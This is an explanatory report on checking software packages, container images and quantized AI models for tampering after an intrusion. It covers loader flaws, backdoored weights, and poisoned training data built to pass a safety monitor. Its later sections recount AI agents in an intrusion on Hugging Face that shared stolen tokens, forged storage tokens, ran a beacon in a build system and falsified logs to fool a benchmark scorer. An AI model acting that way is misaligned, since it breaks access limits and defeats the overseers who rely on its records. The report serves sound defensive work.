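4. If the digests differ, unpack both files and explain every difference.

Most differences between a rebuilt artifact and the published one are harmless. Timestamps are the most common cause, followed by the path of the build folder. Other causes include the order of files in an archive and the compiler version. Developers can prevent many of these differences, for example by making the build use the date of the commit instead of the current time.

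A rebuild can't expose tampering with its inputs. If the original builder and the rebuilder both download the same malicious library, they will produce identical infected packages. A rebuild from a malicious commit will also match the original package.

### Debian's rate as a benchmark

When Debian builds a package, it saves a `.buildinfo` file that describes the build environment. A separate service, reproduce.debian.net, uses these files to repeat each build and compares the result with the package Debian distributes. In May 2026, Levsen reported that 97.2% of the packages for amd64 processors in Debian's next release matched, as did 98.3% of the packages that work on every type of processor. An older test by Reproducible Builds, the project behind much of this work, varies the build conditions and gives 95.2% for amd64.

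Reaching these rates took over a decade of work and more than 4,300 bug fixes. Debian has now started to enforce reproducibility. In *bits from the release team*, Gevers (2026) announced that Debian no longer allows new packages into the next release if they can't be reproduced, or new versions of previously reproducible packages if they no longer can be. Maintainers can ask for exceptions.

A mismatch between a rebuild and the published artifact is more informative when rebuilds usually match. If a package had matched at every release before an intrusion, a mismatch during it would give an investigator a strong lead, but a mismatch would mean very little if the package had never matched.

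Users also have to trust whoever does the rebuilding, so Levsen encourages other people to run their own rebuilders. Five or six exist for Debian. The June report from Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a tool that stops a Debian system from installing a package until a chosen number of rebuilders have confirmed it. The demonstration uses two, so an intruder would have to compromise Debian's build machines and also get both rebuilders to confirm the tampered package.

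### Python packages

Python packages are far from Debian's level. Dietrich and White (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, tried to rebuild 10,449 popular PyPI releases with two automatic tools, Oracle's macaron and Google's oss-rebuild:

| | macaron | oss-rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Releases it could rebuild | 7,106 (68.0%) | 5,908 (56.5%) |
| Rebuilt wheels identical to the published wheel | 1,092 (15.4%) | 1,131 (19.1%) |
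| Equivalent wheels, among rebuilds whose source also matched | 3,588 of 5,960 (60.2%) | 4,374 of 5,541 (78.9%) |

The study left out packages with compiled parts. Many machine-learning libraries have such parts, so their results would probably be worse.

Rebuilds often failed because the rebuilding tool could not find the right source or an old build tool. Two LiteLLM releases failed, one because oss-rebuild did not support its build tool and the other because macaron lacked the exact build-tool version it required.

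Even a successful build may start from the wrong commit. Macaron tried to rebuild version 1.5.2 of the package freezegun from the commit listed in the package's attestation. That commit had started the release workflow, but a later one updated the version number, so macaron built version 1.5.1. Release tags are not fully reliable either. In July, Reproducible Builds (2026) summarized a study of 2,984 PyPI packages in which finding the commit by tag seemed to work for only 85%. The researchers proposed comparing file contents instead.

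Most of the harmless differences that Dietrich and White found were in metadata. In this invented example, a company compares a published wheel with its rebuild:

| File in the wheel | Published | Rebuilt | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `app.py` | 2cf2… | 2cf2… | The code is the same |
| `WHEEL` | setuptools 75.6.0 | setuptools 75.8.0 | The rebuilder used a newer build tool |
| `RECORD` | Lists three other files | Lists two other files | It changes whenever any other file does |
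| `start.pth` | Present | Absent | None, so the company has to investigate |

Dietrich and White wrote a program, daleq4py, that removes the harmless differences by fixed rules and compares what remains. For example, it ignores RECORD because it computes the digest of every file itself. It accepted three to four times as many rebuilds as a strict comparison. Reducing false alarms matters because engineers who receive thousands of them tend to stop reading them. However, users have to trust the rules, which the researchers reviewed by hand but did not prove correct.

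### Container images

Images contain an operating system and many packages, so two builds can differ in more ways. In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) tried 2,000 GitHub projects with instructions for building an image, and 1,123 still built. Solarin built each of those twice with the same tools, and only 30 (2.7%) gave identical images. Fixing the timestamps made another 209 (18.6%) identical, but the remaining 884 (78.7%) still differed.

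Besides timestamps, the differences came from installation logs, leftover caches and dependencies without a fixed version. Developers can avoid most of these by deleting logs and caches during the build and requesting each base image by its digest.

Solarin compared pairs of new builds, but matching an image published months ago is harder. In one attempt to reproduce an official Go language image, two of the five layers differed from the published ones, by nine bytes and two bytes. The layer containing the Go software matched exactly.

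Publishers can also compare builds before an intrusion. According to the June report from Reproducible Builds, the DevGuard project builds each of its images on GitHub and on a separate GitLab system, then compares the digests. An intruder who controlled only one of the systems could not add anything to an image without causing a mismatch.

### Why repeating a training run rarely works

The equivalent check for a model would be to train it again. This would cost about as much as the original training, which is prohibitive for a large language model, and even then the new weights would probably differ from the originals.

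One reason is deliberate randomness, since training usually starts from random weights and shuffles the data. *SciCheck* (2026) points out that two honest runs with different starting weights end in different but equally valid models. A producer can remove this difference by recording the random seeds, the numbers from which a program generates its random choices.

Rounding is harder to control. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A graphics processor splits a long sum into many parts and combines them in a pattern that depends on the hardware. The resulting rounding differences can accumulate over a long training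 run.

A model's training can be repeated exactly under controlled conditions. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites earlier work that reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly, but warns that changing the processor or software version can alter the result. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 as a large model whose training software produces the same bits each time.

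A producer can also repeat only part of the training. *OPEN-1B* (2026) comes with a program for auditing any single step of that model's main training run on ordinary hardware, including graphics processors from NVIDIA and Apple. A producer who saved checkpoints and the order of the data could similarly replay selected steps from the exposure window. Without special software, the replay would match only approximately, and a very small change might be impossible to distinguish from the normal mismatch.

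### Conversion and quantization

Many people run a smaller copy of a model rather than the weights its producer trained. A common format for these copies is GGUF, used by llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. To make one, somebody converts the producer's files to GGUF, usually with 16-bit numbers, and then quantizes the result, which means storing the weights at lower precision, often about 4 bits each.

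These steps are much better candidates for a rebuild, since they involve no training and one ordinary computer can repeat them. But quantization also depends on rounding. The program divides the weights into small blocks, chooses a scale for each block, and stores each weight as a small whole number that, multiplied by the scale, is close to the original weight. In a simplified case, a weight of 0.25 is stored as 3 if the scale is 0.0999, but as 2 if the scale is 0.1001. A tiny rounding difference in the search for the best scale can therefore change the stored file.

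In October 2026, Liu and Tsai measured how many published GGUF files an outsider could re-derive (*What You Sign Is Not What You Run*). They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August. Two had no usable weight file, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. For each, they examined one file's header and the model card (the description on the repository's page).

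None of the 198 fully recorded the build environment, which includes the llama.cpp version and how it was compiled, such as the processor type and compiler settings. GGUF has no field for these details, so the files' metadata could not have held a complete record. Only 19 model cards stated the llama.cpp version, and none fully described the rest.

The source files were much easier to find. The original weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of the 198 (74.7%). This figure is an upper bound, because it counts a fine-tuned model if its parent's weights are public. If the repository itself has to include a high-precision GGUF file, the number falls to 111 (56.1%).

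### Supplying the missing settings

The result of 0 out of 198 describes what publishers disclose and does not mean that nobody could ever rebuild the files. Liu and Tsai tested this on four repositories from one publisher, bartowski, who discloses more than most. Each had a 4-bit and an 8-bit file, so there were eight to rebuild, on x86 (the processor family that includes amd64) and on arm64, which recent Apple computers use:

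| Files | With the card's information alone | With the missing settings, on x86 | With the missing settings, on arm64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B and 2B, 4-bit | 0 of 2 match | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B and 2B, 8-bit | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, both files | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 8-bit | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 4-bit | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
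| Total | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

A match here means that all the weights were identical. Liu and Tsai did not compare the metadata, because llama.cpp can write local file paths into it.

One missing setting was the recipe, which sets the precision of each part of a model. The publisher had kept some parts of the Qwen3.5 models at higher precision than the standard preset does. A verifier can read the recipe from the published file's header, but after an intrusion the verifier should take it from a record the intruder couldn't edit.

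The other was a compiler setting. A processor can calculate a × b + c in two steps and round after each, or in a single step and round once. Compilers for arm64 often choose the single step, which can change the scale the program picks. Liu and Tsai quantized one model into four formats on both an x86 and an arm64 computer. Three of the four outputs differed between the machines with the default settings, but all four matched with the option `-ffp-contract=off`, which forces two steps.

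The option had almost no effect on quality. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better), rose from 10.744 to 10.750. This 0.06% increase is too small to distinguish from chance. The test covered only one model and one format. A proposal to make the option standard in llama.cpp was still open in September.

The two 8-bit files that failed to match on arm64 each had one group of weights in which blocks of zeros were encoded differently, so the bytes differed even though the weights had the same values. The 4-bit 7B file failed more seriously, with only 170 of 339 groups of weights matching in the best attempt. The llama.cpp version used to make it adapts to the exact processor of the computer that compiles it. Nothing suggests tampering, but after an intrusion, a rebuild could not have shown that this file was unaltered.

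A publisher also has to keep the importance matrix, which holds statistics about which weights matter most and is computed by running the model on sample text. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text and software version. None of its 186 entries exactly matched the original's, and using it changed 141 of 335 groups of weights in the quantized model.

### Why signatures leave a gap

A quantized copy has different bytes from the original files, so the original producer's signature can't verify it. The person who made the copy can sign it, but that signature shows only who signed it, not whether it was faithfully derived from the original. A dishonest publisher could sign a backdoored copy, and an honest one with a compromised computer could do so unknowingly.

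A model's producer can make the converted and quantized copies itself, so that users depend on one company without also having to trust a third party. IBM does this for its Granite models with an automated system called *gguf*. If an intruder reached that system, users would still need a rebuild to check its output.

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a list of all the inputs, including the digest of the original weights. Independent rebuilders could then repeat the quantization and publish their results in a transparency log.

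### Approximate checks and harmful originals

A verifier who can't reproduce the original build environment may miss tampering by accepting a file that nearly matches the rebuild. Liu and Tsai tested how much tampering could go undetected this way. In one comparison, a legitimate change of compiler setting altered 0.22% of the weights, mostly by very small amounts. Random tampering with the codes typically moved each affected weight about 20 times as far, so a statistical test could often distinguish the two. But a verifier who did not know the build environment had to allow for more legitimate variation, and about two million random edits could then go undetected in a model of 1.5 billion parameters.

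A deliberate attacker can have a larger effect with a smaller change. Liu and Tsai made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by slightly changing the weights for a single word, and none of their statistical tests detected the change. The same method failed on another of their three prompts. An exact comparison would have detected any of these edits.

Rebuilding only a random sample of the file is also unreliable for detecting small changes. If an intruder altered *m* of a file's *N* blocks and the verifier checks *k* blocks at random, the chance of finding at least one altered block is at least 1 − e^(−*km*/*N*). A model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million blocks. If 100 of them were altered, the verifier would have to check about 810,000 blocks for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one were altered, the same chance would require checking 95% of the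 file.

Even an exact match does not show that the original was safe. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can prepare full-precision weights whose malicious behavior stays hidden until somebody quantizes them. A defender who quantizes those weights again would reproduce the harmful file exactly.

### What to record before an intrusion

| Artifact | What the publisher should save |
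|---|---|
| Package | The exact commit, the build instructions, and copies of the build tools and dependencies |
| Container image | The same, plus the digest of the base image and the date used for timestamps |
| Quantized model | The digests of the original and 16-bit files, the exact recipe, the importance matrix, the tokenizer and other metadata, the versions of the converter and llama.cpp, and the compiler, its settings and the processor type |
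| Trained model | The full training record described earlier, plus the checkpoints themselves |

A publisher that records only the version numbers of its inputs may be unable to rebuild an artifact later, because old files disappear from the internet. The July report from Reproducible Builds summarizes a test of 18,904 Android app versions that the app store F-Droid had once reproduced exactly. Only 83% could still be rebuilt, and missing dependencies caused 76% of the failures. Of the versions that did build, 94% were still identical. The publisher should therefore keep copies of the inputs themselves, in storage that its build system cannot overwrite.

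It should also try a rebuild from these records on a different computer soon after each release. A missing setting is much easier to find while the original build machine still exists.

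## Looking for harm in files that nobody altered

A malicious model that an attacker uploads from their own account will pass every comparison with a trusted reference, because it was already harmful when the reference was made. After comparing files, an operator still has to examine what they contain and what they do.

### Files that run code when a program loads them

Loading a pickle file can run code because the file is a list of instructions for rebuilding a Python object, and those instructions can include importing a function and calling it. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns of attacks that use this and notes that pickle is the default format for PyTorch weights.

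Safetensors, Hugging Face's alternative to pickle, stores only arrays of numbers and a description of their layout. PyTorch can also read pickle files in a restricted mode, `weights_only`, which accepts little besides numerical arrays. Either way, the user has to get the code that defines the model's structure separately, and that code can be malicious too.

Some formats describe the whole model as structured text, which looks like harmless data. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) tested two of these formats that had been presented as secure by their developers: Keras with its "safe mode" switched on, and Skops, which Hugging Face introduced for models made with the scikit-learn library. They found six flaws, each of which let a model file run an attacker's code as it loaded.

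In Keras, a model's configuration could name an ordinary Python function where the loader expected a network layer, and the loader would call that function. Keras then restricted which modules a configuration could use, but the researchers got around the restriction with functions from Keras itself. For files in an older format, Keras ignored safe mode without telling the user. Two of the Skops flaws arose because the loader checked one part of an entry and acted on another. The developers have fixed all six flaws, most recently in Keras 3.11.3 and Skops 0.13.0.

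Google's security team told Digregorio and colleagues that "models are code" and that it no longer treats safe mode as a security boundary. Users seem to trust safe mode much more. The researchers surveyed a small sample of 53 people who had loaded or shared models. Respondents' average comfort with loading a shared Keras model rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 when safe mode was on, and the number worried about malicious code fell from 44 to 8.

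### The Diffusers flaws

Some models need custom code, which Hugging Face's libraries are supposed to run only if the user sets the option `trust_remote_code`. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) showed how a repository could get around this in Diffusers, a library for models that generate images, video and audio. The attack turned a repository's contents into running code, as did the malicious datasets that let OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face.

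Diffusers first fetched a model's configuration and checked whether it asked for custom code. It then fetched the remaining files and loaded the model. Because the check covered only the first step, there were several ways past it:

- The loader ran any file called `None.py`, a name the check did not look for. An operator can search its repositories for this file.
- An attacker could change the repository between the two requests, a gap of about 0.3 seconds.
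- Loading a model from the user's own disk could skip the check entirely.

OSV's *CVE-2026-44513* confirms that some of these attacks worked even when the user had explicitly refused remote code. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0. Zaban and Shani, who published the details on July 27, date the fix to April 30, while *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) dates it to May 1. Older container images may still include a vulnerable version.

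The 0.3-second gap could also mislead an investigator. The owner of a popular repository could briefly add malicious code, infect the few people who were downloading at the time, and then remove the commit from the history. The branch head would then match an earlier record, and only the platform's upload log would show the change.

Users can close this gap by requesting a specific commit, so that both requests return the same version. This doesn't help if that commit already contains the malicious file. Zaban and Shani also reported a similar flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models. After a user approved a model's code, some loading routes could fetch and run a newer version of that code and only print a warning. Hugging Face has acknowledged the problem.

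### What the scanners on Hugging Face find

Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists scans for malware, pickle files and leaked secrets, plus third-party scanners from Protect AI and JFrog. ClamAV looks for ordinary malware. The pickle scanner lists the modules a file imports and flags suspicious ones. Protect AI compares files with a list of known threats to particular formats. JFrog looks for code that runs when a file is loaded and tries to judge whether it is malicious. VirusTotal (2025) announced in October that its results would also appear beside files on the site.

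With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their attacks and several comparison models. The main results were:

| Test file | Harmful? | Protect AI | JFrog | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras, with a Python function in place of a layer | Yes | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Keras, reusing its own functions | Yes | Suspicious | Stuck in the queue | None |
| Two Skops files with misleading entries | Yes | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
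| Pickle file with a name ending in `.skops` | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras, with harmful custom code | Yes | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras, with harmless custom code | No | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras, without custom code | No | No issue | No issue | Safe |

ClamAV found nothing in any of the files. The pickle scanner reported that the pickle file was "not a pickle", but flagged the same file once the researchers gave it a name ending in `.pkl`.

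The two Skops results are the most worrying, because Hugging Face labeled harmful files "Safe" when none of its scanners supported the format and the accurate label would have been "Not scanned". False alarms are also a problem, since users who see many of them may start to ignore warnings. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* acknowledges that code inside model weights is not always malicious, and JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that Hugging Face's "Dangerous" mark can appear on harmless files and be missing from harmful ones.

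The researchers chose these eleven files to probe the scanners for weaknesses, so the results can't give an overall error rate. The scanners may also have improved since 2025.

Scanning is still useful alongside integrity checks because it needs no earlier record. It can catch a malicious pickle file that first appeared during the exposure window and so has no trusted reference. But it would miss the change if an intruder replaced one set of safetensors weights with another, which a digest comparison would catch. After an intrusion, it makes sense to scan every new or changed file and to rescan older ones with the latest threat definitions. The operator should store each result with the file's digest, because if the result is tied only to the file's name, a replacement could be given the old file's "Safe" label.

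### False and reused names

A user can also download an unaltered file from the wrong publisher. According to The Hacker News (2026), OpenAI released Privacy Filter in April 2026. The model finds and removes personal information in text. On May 7, HiddenLayer found a malicious imitation of it on Hugging Face.

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that the attacker copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole passwords and other credentials. The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names matching one of two auto-generated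 patterns. Hugging Face has removed the repository.

A digest would have been of limited use in this investigation. The script fetched its commands from a public web page, so the attacker could change what it did without changing the file. HiddenLayer also found a nearly identical script in six repositories under another account. Its digest was different, so a search for the first script's digest would have missed all six. Both versions fetched commands from the same web address.

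Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. An attacker could then upload a malicious model under the old name, and programs that requested the original model by name would download the malicious one.

Users might notice a problem if the owner had deleted the model along with the account, because their programs would stop working until the attacker replaced it. They would have no such warning if the owner had first transferred the model elsewhere, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one until someone registers the old account and recreates the model there.

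Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both offered models from deleted Hugging Face accounts. On each service, they took over an abandoned name and uploaded a model that gave them access to the machine running it. Google learned of the problem in February 2025. It now scans daily for models whose author's account no longer exists and blocks their deployment.

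Requesting a specific commit should protect users here, because the attacker's new repository won't contain the old commit. An operator comparing branch heads would see what looks like a rewritten history, and should check whether the account is new before assuming the change was routine cleanup. Owners can help by keeping their old account after they transfer its models.

### Behavior hidden in weights

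A safetensors file contains no code, but its weights can hold a backdoor. *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment* describes one that researchers made by training a model on insecure code marked with a particular tag, which became the trigger.

Such training can affect a model's behavior well beyond code. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* describes how models trained to write insecure code also encouraged users to harm themselves and argued that AI should enslave humans. The researchers behind the paper published deliberately misaligned models on Hugging Face for others to study. These models would pass every integrity check because they are exactly what the researchers meant to upload.

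A scanner that looks for malicious code will find none in such weights. Testing the model's answers can help, but the tester may never come across the trigger. *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment* used four-token tags for one model (a token is a short piece of text that a model reads as a unit). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁰ possible four-token sequences, far too many to try.

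Comparing digests is a much better defense than testing when an intruder adds hidden behavior to an existing model, because it reveals the change even if nobody knows what the change does. If the model was harmful from the start, the operator has to rely on behavioral tests and what it knows about the publisher.

### Training data that passes screening

Harmful training data can also look innocent. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, told Anthropic's model Claude to write data that would misalign a small research model but still pass a monitor similar to the ones Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practice against the monitor, and it succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by hiding the behavior in fiction and role-play.

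The test deliberately favored the attacker by allowing practice against the monitor, which a real attacker might not have. Anthropic also uses other defenses and never deployed the resulting models. Still, the result shows that passing one such screen is weak evidence that a dataset is harmless.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) found a similar gap without trying to evade a screen. The researchers trained models on false facts, using two versions of the data for each fact. Only one version made the models misaligned, but two automatic screens flagged almost nothing in either:

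| Training data | Flagged by Llama Guard 4 | Flagged by a GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 75.8% | 95.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| The most-flagged set of false facts | 2.25% | 1.25% |

The screens worked well on openly harmful advice. A program could also tell the two versions of the false facts apart by their wording, but the wording did not show which version to remove.

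If an intruder edits a dataset, comparing it with a copy made before the edit is more reliable than screening its contents. If the data was poisoned before upload, both methods may fail. A producer who has recorded which datasets went into each model can at least find the affected models once somebody discovers the poisoning.

### How flagged models spread

By the time a scanner flags a model, many projects may already depend on it. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 models on Hugging Face that Protect AI's database had flagged by January 2026:

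| Where they looked | Flagged models they found | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Fine-tuned models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models |
| Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 Spaces |

One flagged model, a text classifier called `lxyuan/distilbert-student`, appeared in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 Spaces. Other people had fine-tuned it into 24 further models, and only four of these had moved to safetensors.

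A flagged model may be harmless. The flagged model that appeared most often in code was one Hugging Face made for software tests, and the scanners used to compile such lists produce false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues also examined a smaller set of Python files and found 553 places where the code loaded a flagged model in a way they considered vulnerable. That count may be too high, because it includes 16 Keras calls that didn't mention safe mode, which current versions of Keras turn on by default. But 48 calls to Transformers explicitly allowed remote code, and none of the recurring patterns included a check of the model's digest or origin.

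### What a signature is still good for

Supporters of signing can reply that signatures were never meant to certify that a file is safe. Nguyen and colleagues cite Meiklejohn and colleagues, who see the same supply-chain problem in models as in software packages and propose signatures and provenance attestations as a remedy. Signing helps most after somebody discovers that a file is harmful, because the signature shows who vouched for the file and the signed digest identifies every exact copy to recall.

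This argument is stronger on recall, the share of derived models that a search finds. Nguyen and colleagues had to find derived models through tags on the models' pages, and they think their figures are probably too low. The signed links that CoSAI describes between models would make the search more complete, especially for quantized copies, which a search by digest misses.

Holding the signer responsible is harder. The attacker behind the fake Privacy Filter could have signed it with a throwaway account, and the signature would not have identified them. A user who required OpenAI's signature would have rejected the fake, but this works only if OpenAI signs the real model. A signature can also identify a victim, as the valid provenance on the malicious TanStack packages did, but investigators then know whose systems to examine first.

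## Judging a statement that everything is clean

An operator often tells users the result of its checks in a single sentence. On July 16, three days after cutting off the agents, Hugging Face announced that it had "found no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces, and that its container images and published packages were "verified clean". It was then still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customer data.

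### Five questions for any such statement

1. Which artifacts did the operator check, and which versions of them?
2. What did it compare them with?
3. Could the intruder have altered that reference, or the logs behind the conclusion?
4. Who did the checking?
5. Can anyone outside the company repeat it?

An operator can answer all of these in a short paragraph. This one is invented:

> On July 15 we compared all 412 images published before July 9 with the digests in an offline backup from July 8. All 412 matched. We have withdrawn the nine images built since July 9 until we can rebuild them. An outside security firm, named below, repeated the comparison on its own machines. The full list of digests follows.

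The admission about the nine images makes the rest of the statement more believable, and anyone who runs one of the other 412 images can look up its digest.

It also helps to describe access, modification and publication in separate sentences, as *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recommends. A single reassuring sentence can hide the differences between them. For example, an intruder may have had write access without using it, or may have changed a file that never reached a user.

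### Why "verified clean" is the stronger claim

"No evidence of tampering" describes what a company knows, so its value depends on how hard the company looked. A company that had not opened a single file could truthfully say it. "Verified clean" means that somebody checked the artifacts and they passed. If an altered image turned up later, "verified clean" would be wrong, but "no evidence of tampering" would still have been true when Hugging Face said it.

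| Question | Public models, datasets and Spaces | Images and packages |
|---|---|---|
| Which artifacts? | "Public, user-facing" ones, so not private repositories | Container images and published packages, with no list of versions |
| Compared with what? | No details | Nothing on July 16, "expected digests" in the July 27 timeline |
| Could the intruder have altered the reference or logs? | No details | No details |
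| Who checked? | Apparently Hugging Face, which was also working with unnamed outside specialists | The same |
| Can outsiders repeat it? | Only for files of which they have an older copy | Only for versions whose digests they saved earlier |

The weaker wording for users' files was probably the honest choice, because Hugging Face could not confirm uploads on their owners' behalf. Three days was also very little time to examine millions of repositories. But it could have said more about what it did, such as whether it had compared branch heads with an earlier copy.

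"Clean" is a slight overstatement even for the images and packages, since a matching digest shows only that a file is unchanged. LiteLLM's statement after the March attack was better on the last two questions, because LiteLLM named its outside reviewer and published tables of digests, though with gaps.

### What the later accounts added

The July 27 timeline made the claim about images and packages much stronger by naming digests as the basis of the check. Hugging Face also moved to firmer wording about users' files, stating in text quoted by Schneier on Security that no customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages "were affected" apart from the five datasets the agents had opened. The quoted passage does not describe a comparison that would support this claim, although it sounds like a finding rather than a statement that no evidence was found.

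On August 26, OpenAI published its own technical report, which has several details that matter for Hugging Face's statement.

According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorized commits or branches. OpenAI reports that on July 13 the agents modified a private Hugging Face source repository, opened a draft pull request and made the build system run a "network beacon", a signal to an outside address. Somebody then closed the pull request and deleted the branch, and nothing was merged or released. The two accounts may be compatible if Hugging Face meant that no unauthorized change remained or shipped. A reviewer who listed only the branches that existed after July 13 would have missed the deleted one.

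So the agents' code ran in the build system. That doesn't undermine a digest match for an image built before the intrusion. For an image built afterwards, Hugging Face would also have to rule out leftovers such as a poisoned cache, which the TanStack attackers used to get into a release.

The second concerns users' accounts. On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts had write access, and shared the tokens with other agents. Anyone with these tokens could have changed those users' models through ordinary uploads. OpenAI describes agents creating repositories and committing stolen data to public datasets, but does not report any changes to model weights.

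OpenAI also found that on May 26, agents in an unrelated research workload had used exposed user tokens to commit a file to a Hugging Face repository and set up a proxy Space. OpenAI has no evidence that this is connected to the July incident. A check limited to July would still have missed it, and the owners of those accounts would probably want to know about it.

On July 12 the agents also forged a token that let them read from Xet, Hugging Face's internal storage service. They might have been able to use the same signing key to forge write tokens, though OpenAI reports no such attempt. According to breached.company, an unsigned secondary account, attempts to reach the Hub's main production database timed out. If that is right, the agents are less likely to have altered the platform's records of its repositories.

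The container images needed checking even if the agents' motive was narrow. From July 9, agents attacked the package proxy inside OpenAI's network and made it store an image they controlled under the name of a trusted one. This tampering happened at OpenAI rather than at Hugging Face, and OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran the substitute.

### How far to trust the logs

Hugging Face reconstructed much of the intrusion from the agents' logs on the outside sandbox, where the agents had full control. Outside investigators describe a large effort by the agents to falsify records of their own actions to fool the benchmark's automatic scorer (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw changed the logs that its graders and monitors read, but this finding doesn't cover the sandbox.

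This is another reason to prefer the claim about images and packages, because a digest comparison doesn't depend on accurate logs, while the claim about users' models may well depend on them.

### Has anyone outside checked?

Several outside groups have worked on the incident, but none appears to have published a forensic examination of Hugging Face's artifacts:

- The specialists who worked with Hugging Face have no public report.
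- CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its key findings. OpenAI says it retained outside experts, including CrowdStrike, to assist its lawyers, which may be why there is no separate public report.
- METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, did publish a report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Their subject was why the agents behaved as they did. By Forlini's account, OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13.
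- Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) had hundreds of corporate security chiefs as reviewers, but it offers lessons for security teams rather than an examination of Hugging Face's files.

breached.company counts four "independent accounts" that support one another on the forensics. They do agree on how the agents got in, which is valuable because OpenAI and Hugging Face had different logs. But OpenAI could not confirm from its own network that Hugging Face's published images matched a good reference.

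Hugging Face's public replay of the intrusion lets anyone follow the recovered actions, but outsiders can't use it to repeat the checks either, because the company removed or generalized hostnames and other identifying details.

### What a clean sample can show

An operator may say that it found no tampering in a random sample, for example 3,000 of the 3 million repositories on a hub.

If an intruder had altered 0.1% of the hub, or 3,000 repositories, each repository in the sample would have a 99.9% chance of being unaltered. The chance that all 3,000 sampled repositories were unaltered would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the hub's operators can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.1% of its repositories are altered, but that could still be roughly 3,000. In general, if a sample of *n* items contains no bad ones, the 95% upper limit on the fraction of bad items is about 3/*n*.

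The result is much worse for an intruder with a few chosen targets:

| Repositories altered | Chance that a sample of 3,000 includes at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2,850,000 |
| 10 | 1.0% | about 777,000 |
| 100 | 9.5% | about 88,500 |
| 1,000 | 63% | about 9,000 |
| 3,000 | 95% | about 3,000 |

The July agents opened five customer datasets. If they had altered all five, a sample of this size would have had a 0.5% chance of including at least one.

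These figures also hold only if the check always detects an altered repository. Comparing files with their pointers, for example, would miss anything uploaded with a stolen token. A random sample also gives an abandoned test model the same weight as one with millions of downloads, although an intruder would care much more about the second.

A hub needs a full check if the intruder could write to something that all repositories share, such as the object storage or the main database, because any file could have been altered. A full check also makes sense where it takes little computing, such as comparing every branch head and all of the operator's own images and packages.

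If the intruder had only certain users' tokens, and re-reading all the stored files would take months, the hub should work in order of risk:

1. Every repository that a stolen credential could write to.
2. Other repositories that changed during the exposure window.
3. The most downloaded repositories, and those with files that can run code.
4. A random sample of the rest.

After the July intrusion, the first group would have included everything the 14 exposed accounts could write to. The random sample at the end can still detect widespread damage, such as a script that altered one file in a hundred. The operator should report the result for each group separately, so that a complete check of the first doesn't create false confidence in the last. If the list of stolen credentials is missing a token, the repositories that token could write to may end up in the random sample instead of the first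 group.

### What users can do themselves

Hugging Face advised users in July to replace access tokens and review recent account activity, but users can do more without waiting for the operator.

To replace a token, the user has to revoke the old one as well as create a new one. If a machine may be infected with something like the TanStack worm, the user should disconnect it before replacing any tokens. The user should also search their own public repositories for forgotten tokens, since the agents found theirs in a public dataset, and check the account for unfamiliar repositories and Spaces and for changes to existing ones.

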